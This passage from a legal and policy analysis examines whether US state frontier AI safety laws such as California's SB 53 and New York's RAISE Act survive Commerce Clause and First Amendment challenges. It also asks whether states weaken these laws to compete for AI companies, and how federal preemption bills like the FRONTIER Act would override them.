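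California's claim is stronger if the company sells other models in the state. The state could then argue that customers rely on the framework when they decide whether to trust the company, and that a false statement in it misleads them. If the company does no business in California, the state can argue only that an escaped model could harm Californians, as it could harm anyone. A court would probably want a closer connection.

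The New York and Illinois bans on unregistered developers apply only to activity within each state, so they don't cover a model that a developer uses only internally in Texas.

### What the Commerce Clause allows

Even where SB 53 clearly covers a company, the dormant Commerce Clause limits how much a state may burden business elsewhere. Courts look for discrimination against interstate commerce, excessive burdens on it, and control of conduct outside the state.

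A law discriminates if it favours local businesses over competitors from other states. SB 53 imposes the same duties on both, and many of the companies it covers are Californian. Even Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and opposes many state AI laws, accepts that discrimination has little relevance here. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), the firm's fullest account of its legal argument, notes that few AI proposals explicitly treat out-of-state companies worse.

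The extraterritoriality principle, which concerns laws that regulate business conducted wholly outside the state, has been much weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states, so farmers there had to rebuild their barns or give up the California market. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that such effects outside a state make its law almost automatically invalid.

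The Court did not abandon the principle completely. It distinguished the pork law from a law that directly regulates out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the regulating state. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against a Minnesota law on this ground, because it controlled the prices that drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states. A developer that serves Californians resembles the pork farmer, while a company that uses its model only internally and does no business in California is much closer to the out-of-state drug wholesaler.

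Under the Pike balancing test, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona tried to make a grower pack its cantaloupes in the state, mainly so that the fruit would carry Arizona's name. This would have required an expensive new packing plant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

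The justices split over this test in *Ross*. California won by five votes to four, although five justices accepted that its law might heavily burden other states. Four justices found that the pork producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Justice Barrett thought they had, but voted against them because she thought a judge could not compare the costs to farmers with the moral benefits to Californians. The four dissenters also found the alleged burden substantial and would have let the claim continue. (Perault and Ramaswamy overstate the dissenters' position when they write that they would have invalidated the law.)

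Barrett sided with California because she thought courts could not weigh compliance costs against the moral value of treating pigs better. That reasoning may not help the state in an AI case, where the benefits would include avoided deaths or property damage, which are easier to compare with compliance costs.

### The a16z argument and its critics

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that state laws on AI development could fail Pike balancing because they impose large costs outside the state and do little for safety inside it. A developer has to write protocols, run assessments and publish documents, but a malicious company could complete this paperwork and still offer a harmful model. They also argue that small companies suffer most, citing a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for large ones.

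They also argue that developers lack the choices the pork farmers had. A farmer could change the whole farm, raise some pigs separately for California, or stop selling there. An AI developer cannot easily keep its model out of a state once other businesses build on it, and cannot do so at all if it publishes the weights. It also cannot write a safety policy for only one state. Many AI products are free, so their developers cannot respond by raising prices.

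The article dates from September 2025 and criticizes the original RAISE Act, Colorado's first AI Act and a California bill on automated decisions, so much of its criticism does not apply to the current frontier laws. It treated the original RAISE Act's ban on some releases as a greater threat than compliance costs, and that ban is gone. The revenue threshold also exempts start-ups from most of the duties.

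Legal scholars had already challenged the broader argument. In *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001), Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes argued that the Constitution leaves states much more freedom to regulate the internet than courts had assumed. They reasoned that states often regulate out-of-state conduct that causes harm at home, and that a website is no different in principle. Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh added in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) that companies can now cheaply identify users' locations and apply a state's rules only to people in that state.

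That reply works well for rules on access but less well for a safety framework. A company can block Californians, but it cannot give them a separate framework for the same model. The scholars' argument therefore holds only if a company can realistically leave the state, which it can do with a closed model but not with one whose weights are public.

A better answer to a16z is that the burden is small. In *Ross*, the dissenters relied partly on an estimated 9.2 percent increase in costs. The same percentage of revenue would be $46 million a year for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Writing a framework, publishing summaries and reporting incidents should cost far less. SB 53's modest requirements also reduce its benefits, which makes it harder for California to defend, but a court has no reason to strike down a cheap law merely because its benefits are uncertain, since the burden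 has to be clearly excessive relative to those benefits.

California's climate disclosure laws offer a closer comparison than the pork case. They require companies that do business in the state to report on matters well beyond its borders. According to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*, a federal district court dismissed claims that two of these laws, SB 253 and SB 261, unlawfully regulated other states. The court dismissed the SB 253 claim for lack of jurisdiction, so that ruling offers little guidance on the constitutional issue. It dismissed the SB 261 claim because the challengers had not stated a valid one. The SB 261 ruling is encouraging for California, but that law applies only to companies doing business in the state, and SB 53 contains no such limit.

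The current laws should survive a Commerce Clause challenge when applied to companies that are based in the state or serve its residents. A stronger law, such as a California ban on a Texas company training a model in Texas, might not survive, because the burden would be much heavier and the conduct would take place outside California. The most effective controls on training are therefore among the hardest for a state to impose beyond its borders.

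### The right not to speak

The First Amendment is a greater danger to these laws because most of what they require is speech. It limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and it protects companies based in California as much as those elsewhere.

The outcome of a First Amendment challenge often depends on how closely a court examines the law. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. Commercial speech usually receives intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Under the 1985 case *Zauderer*, courts are most lenient with laws that require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products.

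In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered AB 587, a state law that made large social media platforms report how their terms of service dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar subjects. The court held that requiring these reports was probably unconstitutional. It reasoned that a platform's existing terms may be commercial speech, but its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them are a different kind of speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) quotes the opinion at length.

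A separate duty to publish the terms of service stayed in force because X had not appealed on that point (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024).

The Ninth Circuit had already ruled in August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, against a California law's requirement that online services assess whether they might expose children to harmful content. The court treated this requirement as compelled speech, even though companies only had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, not publish them. The ruling also blocked other parts of the law that depended on the assessments. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), which strongly opposes such laws, predicted that the decision would threaten risk assessments in AI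 laws too.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Now that Colorado has replaced its first AI Act, the main court test of AI disclosure is in California. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted material and when the developer collected it. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on December 29, 2025, and asked for an injunction blocking the law while the case continued.

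The company argues that California is forcing it to speak and that the law should face strict scrutiny. It also says the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the law to an ingredient label. Rashkovich is a lawyer at an advocacy group that filed a brief on California's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, from an organisation that usually defends free speech against government control.

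Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of success, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. He added that further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers.

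xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, as reported by Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not published a decision by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and the appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for California would leave the final constitutional question open.

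A broad ruling for xAI could endanger all three frontier laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that supporters of AB 2013 think such a ruling is unlikely but could be disastrous. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, also doubts xAI's claims and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. He thinks the trade-secrets claim is less of a threat to SB 53, because SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

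A narrow win for California would be of limited help to the frontier laws, because a training-data summary describes what a company has already done, while a safety framework must explain how the company thinks about dangers that may never occur.

### Facts are safer than predictions

The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the appeal on the climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. These reports cover facts about a company's operations, and the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny. The court found that requiring companies to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably violated the First Amendment. It applied strict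 scrutiny because those reports required predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

The decision is preliminary, and the panel was divided. Either side could ask for a rehearing or for Supreme Court review, as The National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) points out. But if courts apply the same distinction to frontier AI, some duties are much more likely to survive a legal challenge than others.

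| Duty | Free-speech risk | Interstate-commerce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Low: mainly regulates how companies treat employees | Low for employees in the state |
| Basic facts about a new model | Low: factual product information | Low if the company offers the model in the state |
| Incident reports | Fairly low: mostly facts about past events | Higher if the company and the incident have no link to the state |
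| Illinois's annual audit | Moderate: the check is conduct, but the developer must publish the results | Moderate: covers work done elsewhere |
| Published framework and risk summaries | High: require judgements about future danger | Low to moderate for companies serving the state |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | High: similar judgements, sent privately to the state | High for a purely internal model elsewhere |

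The framework is especially exposed because SB 53 tells developers which subjects to discuss. A company could argue that California is making it express opinions about catastrophe in categories chosen by the state. The duty to publish a justification for each material change looks even more like the compelled reasons in *X Corp.*

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that developers are free to decide what they say on each subject, but that freedom is a poor constitutional defence. AB 587 gave platforms similar freedom by letting them report that they had no definition of hate speech, and the Ninth Circuit still found that the reports compelled them to reveal an opinion.

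California has good replies. A framework describes a company's own product and safety procedures, whereas the climate-risk reports asked companies how a worldwide problem might affect their business. Preventing mass death is a stronger interest than satisfying consumers' curiosity. The legislature also found that voluntary disclosure was inconsistent, which answers the suggestion that the state should just encourage companies to publish more. These arguments might persuade a court to apply intermediate scrutiny, or even to uphold the framework requirement under strict scrutiny, but the outcome is uncertain.

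If courts struck down the requirement to write a framework, developers would no longer have a duty to comply with one, and much of Illinois's audit would have nothing to check. The rest of SB 53 is meant to survive if a court strikes down part of it, so incident reports and whistleblower protections could continue. California would then still learn about some accidents after they happened, but it would lose its main way to hold developers to a plan for preventing them.

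A ruling against California's law would not immediately end the other states' laws. New York and Illinois are in different federal circuits, whose courts may consider Ninth Circuit decisions but do not have to follow them. A developer would have to win in those circuits too, or take the issue to the Supreme Court. Until then, it would still have to publish a framework for New York, which people in California could also read.

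In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. The AI equivalent would be a law requiring particular safeguards, such as a minimum security standard for model weights. It would compel less speech and might do more for safety, but it would also impose higher costs on developers in other states, which would make a Commerce Clause challenge more serious.

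## Do states weaken their rules to keep AI companies?

States could require more of frontier developers than they do. They may hold back because they compete for companies, and a state with strict rules may lose offices, jobs and tax revenue to a state with lax ones. If each state relaxes its rules to avoid that loss, they may all end up with less protection than their residents want. Economists and lawyers have argued about this kind of competition since the 1950s, and many of them think it does no harm.

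### Theories of competition between states

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) asked how a government can find out which public services people want when they have an incentive to understate their wishes and let others pay. He answered that people reveal their wishes by moving. A family that cares about schools picks a town with high taxes and good schools, and a family that doesn't picks a cheaper town. With enough towns, people get roughly the services they would have bought in a market.

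Tiebout's model assumes that people can move freely, know what each town offers and don't need to live near a job. It also assumes that one town's services neither help nor harm other towns. Tiebout wrote about local government and noted that his argument applied less strongly to states. The assumption about effects on other towns is badly wrong for catastrophic AI risk, because people who leave a state with weak rules are still exposed to the models that companies develop there.

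In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that states compete for incorporations by favouring managers at shareholders' expense, in a "race for the bottom". An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and managers have great influence over the choice. Many of the largest companies choose Delaware, which earns substantial revenue from them. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that state law gives shareholders what they want, which Ahdieh (2012) summarises as a "race to the top". He reasoned that investors pay less for shares in a company whose state protects them poorly, so managers who need capital have a reason to choose a state with good law.

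Winter's reply is hard to apply to AI safety. Investors can protect themselves by paying less for a company's shares, but people who might die in an AI-assisted attack have no such dealings with the developer.

Richard Revesz brought the debate to environmental law in a 1992 article, which he restated and defended in a later one. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, argues in four steps:

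- States that compete for industry are selling the right to locate there. Competition is usually good for buyers and sellers of other things, so critics need to explain why it is bad here.
- In an economic model by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, competing governments choose the socially best standard. Each one tightens its pollution rules until residents value a little more clean air exactly as much as the wages it would cost them.
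- The model can fail, but in either direction. A company powerful enough to affect prices can extract rules that are too lax, while a state with market power can impose rules that are too strict.
- If the federal government took over environmental rules, states would compete in other ways, such as by cutting taxes or relaxing other regulations.

Revesz also accepted a "compelling" case for federal action when one state's pollution harms another and the states are unlikely to strike a bargain. His example was tall chimneys, which carry pollution across state lines. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, partly because federal air standards were based on pollution measured near the ground, which gave states a reason to send it elsewhere.

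Like the pollution from those chimneys, the harm from an AI catastrophe could fall mostly on other states. California has about 12 percent of the American population. If a disaster harmed people evenly across the country, about 88 percent of the victims would live in other states, while California would have collected much of the tax revenue from the company responsible. Even a state that weighed its own residents' interests perfectly would therefore regulate too little. This would happen even if states did not compete for companies, so it is a different problem from a race to the bottom, and Revesz's defence of competition does not address it.

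### What a downward race requires

Competition can weaken rules only if companies can move cheaply, moving frees them from the rules, and governments value the companies more than the protection they would give up. If any of these conditions is not met, a threat to leave should have little effect on a well-informed government.

Incorporation in Delaware meets the first two almost perfectly. A company can change its state of incorporation by filing documents, without moving any employees, and the new state's company law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. At the other extreme, a steel company could escape a county's air-quality rules by moving, but it would have to abandon an expensive plant.

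The condition about what governments value is harder to measure. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees called for balanced and responsible policy, but they consistently gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. This suggests that many states would like to attract AI businesses. It is weaker evidence about their attitude to frontier developers, because the committees considered AI across the whole economy. A state can be enthusiastic about AI in hospitals and still insist on safety rules for the companies that build the models.

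### Evidence from clean-air rules

The best evidence on whether regulation drives business away comes from pollution control, because researchers can compare similar factories under different rules. The Clean Air Act sets national standards for several pollutants, and factories that emit a pollutant face much stricter rules in counties that fail the standard for it. A company that wants to expand in one of those counties may have to install the best available equipment and pay for an equal or larger cut in emissions elsewhere in the county.

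Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) used 1.75 million observations of manufacturing plants from 1967 to 1987. Counties moved in and out of compliance, so he could compare the same plant under strict and lenient rules. He could also compare polluting and non-polluting plants in the same county, which helped him separate the effects of regulation from those of a local recession.

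Greenstone estimated that the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to the other counties. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 118,000 to 1.07 million. The central estimate equaled 3.4 percent of all manufacturing jobs. He also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but both confidence intervals include zero.

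The jobs figure measures the gap between strict and lenient counties, not how many jobs the country lost. If a company moves 100 jobs from a strict county to a lenient one, the gap grows by 200, although the strict county lost only 100 jobs and the country lost none. Greenstone notes that the estimate could be twice the true loss in the strict counties if all the work had moved. Some of it probably didn't move, because plants that stayed open in strict counties also grew more slowly.

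*Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, corrects part of this account. Greenstone had inferred each county's status from pollution monitors, but before 1978 the government applied these designations to whole regions. Using the official designations, Cropper, Hu and colleagues found no significant effect on employment between 1969 and 1976. They did find a loss of about 500,000 jobs between 1978 and 1988, after Congress had tightened the rules and the government had begun to designate individual counties. Because both changes came at about the same time, the study cannot show which mattered more.

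Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed studies, most of them comparing countries, of what happened after environmental rules took effect. They found that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where companies build plants. The harm was concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and it was small compared with general trends in production. The rules also encouraged companies to invent cleaner technology, but these inventions did not appear to repay the companies' costs.

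These studies measure how companies respond to rules. The evidence on whether governments then weaken the rules is less comforting. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal mining and air-pollution law. They found the pattern that race-to-the-bottom theory predicts, in which a state relaxes enforcement when its competitors are laxer but does not tighten it when they are stricter.

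They studied how states enforced federal laws that the states could not repeal. A state attorney general could likewise leave a frontier AI law in place but stop looking for violations, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

### What carries over to AI

The current laws are a weak reason for frontier developers to move, partly because compliance probably costs large developers a smaller share of their revenue than it costs polluting factories. American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4 percent of their revenue on environmental compliance in 2005, and about 1 percent in steel, paper and oil refining, according to figures cited by Dechezleprêtre and Sato. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, 0.4 percent would be $2 million a year. A safety framework, some reports and a small compliance team might cost about that much, but that would be a tiny share of revenue for a company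 with tens of billions.

The other difference is that a factory escapes a county's rules by moving, while a developer that left California but kept its users there would mainly weaken the state's claim to regulate its internal work. Some parts of a developer's business also move much more easily than others.

| What could move | Where it is now | Difficulty of moving | Effect on SB 53 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
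| Legal incorporation | Often Delaware | Low | Almost none |
| Head office | San Francisco Bay Area for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Moderate | Small while the company serves Californians |
| Researchers | Concentrated in the Bay Area, with groups in Seattle, New York and London | High | Could weaken California's claim over internal work and whistleblowers |
| Data centres | Mostly outside California, including Texas, Tennessee, Indiana and Louisiana | Low before construction, very high afterwards | Almost none |

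Researchers are the hardest part of an AI company to move because they can refuse to go. California courts do not enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher who wants to stay in San Francisco can probably find similar work at another laboratory nearby. A developer that moved to Austin to save a few million dollars in compliance costs could lose employees who are worth far more than the savings.

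A company can move its head office to another state and still employ engineers in the one it left. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, but opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. A state that loses a famous head office might lose some prestige but keep many of the best-paid jobs.

A stronger law would change this conclusion. If California could order a company to delay a model for six months, the delay might cost billions of dollars, and the company might consider moving its research to weaken the state's authority over its unreleased models. The clean-air evidence supports this, since the clearest job losses came after Congress made the rules stricter.

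### Threats to leave

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, that the AI safety bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It is the best-known warning of this kind about an AI safety law. Wiener replied that technology companies had said the same about the state's privacy law, and that leaving would not exempt them because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based.

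Musk supported SB 1047 a month after announcing that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, a move he blamed on a California law about pupils' gender identity. Companies leave California, but their reasons may have nothing to do with AI regulation. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether OpenAI's warning was right.

A more serious confrontation came in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure and give investors conventional shares. A non-profit controlled the company, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to block the change under the law that protects charitable assets. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state obstructed the restructuring. The company said it had no plans to leave.

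California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in October that he would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The company had agreed to conditions on safety and on the non-profit's control, and Bonta listed its promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. Bonta, who is responsible for overseeing charitable assets, evidently thought the company's location was worth bargaining for. That supports the idea that states value the companies highly, but it does not show that he accepted weaker safety terms in exchange.

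SB 53 took effect two months later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have kept their headquarters in the state, and none has announced that it will leave because of the law. This is evidence against the claim that any binding AI safety law will drive developers out, but it is weaker evidence about strict regulation, because SB 53 is so modest.

### States that advertise light regulation

Competition for data centres is much easier to see. In April 2025 Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law. It protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes, and requires any state restriction to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative model bills, later adopted a version for other states. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar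 measures.

Supporters present these laws partly as a way to attract investment. A company planning a data centre that will run for decades may want a law that makes it hard for the state to restrict how the centre is used. But the laws limit only the government that adopts them, so training a model in Montana would not exempt a developer from California's SB 53. Montana's law also requires a risk-management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure.

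States try to attract data centres mainly with tax breaks. More than 30 offer some sales tax exemption, and Virginia's exemption saved companies nearly $1 billion in the 2023 fiscal year. This fits Revesz's prediction that governments will compete through taxes where they cannot compete through regulation. A state has little to gain from weakening its frontier safety law to attract a data centre, because the law would apply to the developer wherever the centre was built.

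Right-to-compute laws could matter more if states began to regulate training itself. If a state limited very large training runs at data centres inside its borders, for example, a court could strike down the limit under that state's own right-to-compute law. States with such laws would be attractive places to build for developers that feared limits elsewhere.

### From SB 1047 to a common text

Legislators have weakened frontier bills, starting before SB 1047 reached the governor. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed a planned state office for frontier models, dropped criminal penalties for false statements to the state and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

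Other companies still lobbied against the bill, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), which is openly critical of the industry. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto it, objecting that it concentrated on extreme misuse and neglected existing harms such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Wiener said it was the only time in his career that members of Congress had lobbied against one of his bills.

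Newsom's two main objections had little to do with companies leaving. They were that the bill judged models by size and ignored where people would use them. SB 1047 applied only to models above the computing threshold that also cost over $100 million to train, and he thought this limit could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller, specialised models. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

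SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not address the two main objections. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold, adds a revenue test that excludes even more developers from its main duties, and still applies regardless of where people use the model. The biggest change was dropping the earlier bill's shutdown rule, audits and release ban.

This makes it hard to take the veto message as a complete explanation. A defender of Newsom could answer that a crude threshold is more acceptable in a mild law. Applying a transparency rule to the wrong models makes some companies publish unnecessary documents, but the same mistake in a rule on releases could keep a useful product off the market. Newsom had also obtained the evidence he asked for, in the expert report that informed SB 53. But CSIS points out that the report favoured more use of outside evaluators, and legislators still removed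 the audit requirement.

New York followed a similar path more quickly. Its legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. By December, Governor Hochul could offer California's text as a replacement. When she signed the act, she described the result as a unified benchmark among the country's leading technology states. Legislators had also removed an audit requirement from an early version after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition.

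### Competitive weakening or a workable model?

One reading of this history is that states competed for AI companies, so California diluted its law to protect its most valuable industry, and New York, which also wants AI jobs, would not ask for much more. Another is that SB 1047 was an early attempt with defects, SB 53 was a version that could pass, and later states copied it because legislators had already negotiated the wording and developers could comply with several laws at once.

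The order in which states acted does not look much like a race to weaken rules. A state that wanted to take developers from California would offer a weaker law or promise none. New York instead shortened the deadline for incident reports and created a specialist office, and Illinois then added annual audits. CSIS found that Michigan's pending bill also required audits, though it was not close to passing, while the Massachusetts bill made them optional.

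But Illinois had less to lose, because none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters there. Its legislators could impose an audit without much fear of driving one away. California, which has the most to lose, returned to the subject two months later and made its audits voluntary. The competition argument predicts this difference, but it less easily explains why California's legislature passed SB 1047, the most demanding of these bills, when the companies it would regulate were already threatening to leave.

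Ordinary lobbying explains more of the record than competition between states does. Developers and investors can persuade a governor that a bill is badly designed, too expensive or harmful to innovation even if they would never move. If fear that companies would leave California had weakened SB 1047, a national law would remove the problem, because companies could not escape it by moving to Texas. If lobbying weakened it, the same companies can lobby Congress. Revesz made this point about pollution, arguing that industries with a lot at stake can overwhelm a scattered public in Washington as well as in a state capital.

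Threats to leave may also work as lobbying. A governor cannot be sure a company is bluffing, and may soften a bill slightly rather than risk being blamed for a famous employer's departure. States could make such threats less effective by adopting the same strict rule together, since a company would then have fewer places to go and more customers to lose. States copied SB 53's modest requirements and could copy Illinois's audit requirement too, especially if the first audits in 2028 prove affordable.

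Company law suggests that state legislators may feel more pressure from the federal government than from other states. Most companies that do not incorporate in Delaware stay in their home state, so Delaware has few serious rivals. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that its main competitor is the federal government, which can take over any issue it considers important enough. Frontier AI law is similar. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, and Utah's frontier bill failed after the White House opposed it. No rival state has put comparable pressure on New York or Utah.

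## Can Washington override the state laws?

Congress can override the state frontier laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so alone. An executive order displaces state law only if it uses a power granted by the Constitution or Congress, and neither has granted a power to cancel state AI laws. A president can sue states, attach conditions to some federal money and ask agencies to interpret their existing powers broadly. Even people who want fewer state rules tend to accept this division of power. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in May 2026 that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

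### From a moratorium to a bill with safety rules

Congress's first serious attempt to override state AI laws was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending bill. Section 43201(c) of the original version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud law, but did not replace the state rules with federal safety rules.

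Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, provided that its contents affect the budget. Senators therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding, so a state that wanted the money would have to stop regulating AI. The Senate removed this version by 99 votes to 1. The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter ban collapsed.

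Supporters of a ban on state AI rules tried again in November 2025 with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering adding a ban to the bill, and President Trump urged them to do so "or pass a separate Bill" (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws in December.

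In a legislative framework sent to Congress on March 20, 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force, and Congress still had to write a bill. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that any such bill would need support from both parties.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would pair a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development with federal duties for the largest developers, making it the first of the federal preemption attempts to offer substantial safety rules in exchange. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI nevertheless said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence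 Act of 2026*. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the preemption clause in court, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The frontier safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with narrower preemption.

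### What counts as regulating development?

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over what happens once a model is in use.

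DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the clause could preempt all three frontier laws, and Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" them. The dispute was only about how many other state laws the clause would preempt.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no precedent for it. He compares it with two phrases Congress has used. A clause covering state laws "relating to" AI would be very broad, because any connection with AI might be enough. The federal law on spam email displaces state laws that "expressly regulate" commercial email, so a court looks mainly at the subject the state law names, which lawyers call a facial test. Under a functional test, a court asks what the state law makes companies do in practice.

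The difference between a facial and a functional test matters most for laws on finished products. Suppose a state bans companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law would survive a facial test because its text regulates deployment. Under a functional test, the court would ask how a company could comply. The law would probably survive if a filter on the chatbot's answers were enough, but if the developer had to retrain the model, a company could argue that the state was in effect regulating development. The result might change as filters improved.

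Bullock expects courts to prefer the functional test, partly because of *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A California law required slaughterhouses to immediately and humanely kill pigs and other livestock that arrived unable to walk, and barred them from selling the meat. (Bullock mistakenly describes the case as one about inhumanely raised pigs.) Federal law already regulated slaughterhouses and barred states from adding different requirements for their operations.

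The Supreme Court unanimously rejected California's argument that its sales ban regulated only what slaughterhouses sold, not how they operated. The Court reasoned that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and that if it were allowed, a state could impose any rule by banning the sale of meat from slaughterhouses that didn't follow it. A state that banned the sale of models trained without a particular safety technique would face the same objection.

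The comparison has limits. The meat law's preemption clause is broader than the June draft's, as Bullock acknowledges. The Court also distinguished California's law from state bans on slaughtering horses for human food, which keep horses out of slaughterhouses altogether rather than regulating how workers handle them. A state could argue that a ban on companion chatbots for children is more like the horse slaughter bans, because it removes a product from a market without regulating how developers train their models.

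### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan changed their approach in July. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the phrase "specifically regulating the development" and lists the subjects that states could no longer regulate. Under section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

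- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, of its safety-test results, and of other facts about a model that bear on that risk;
- outside audits, certification or verification of a developer's work on catastrophic risk;
- reports to government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

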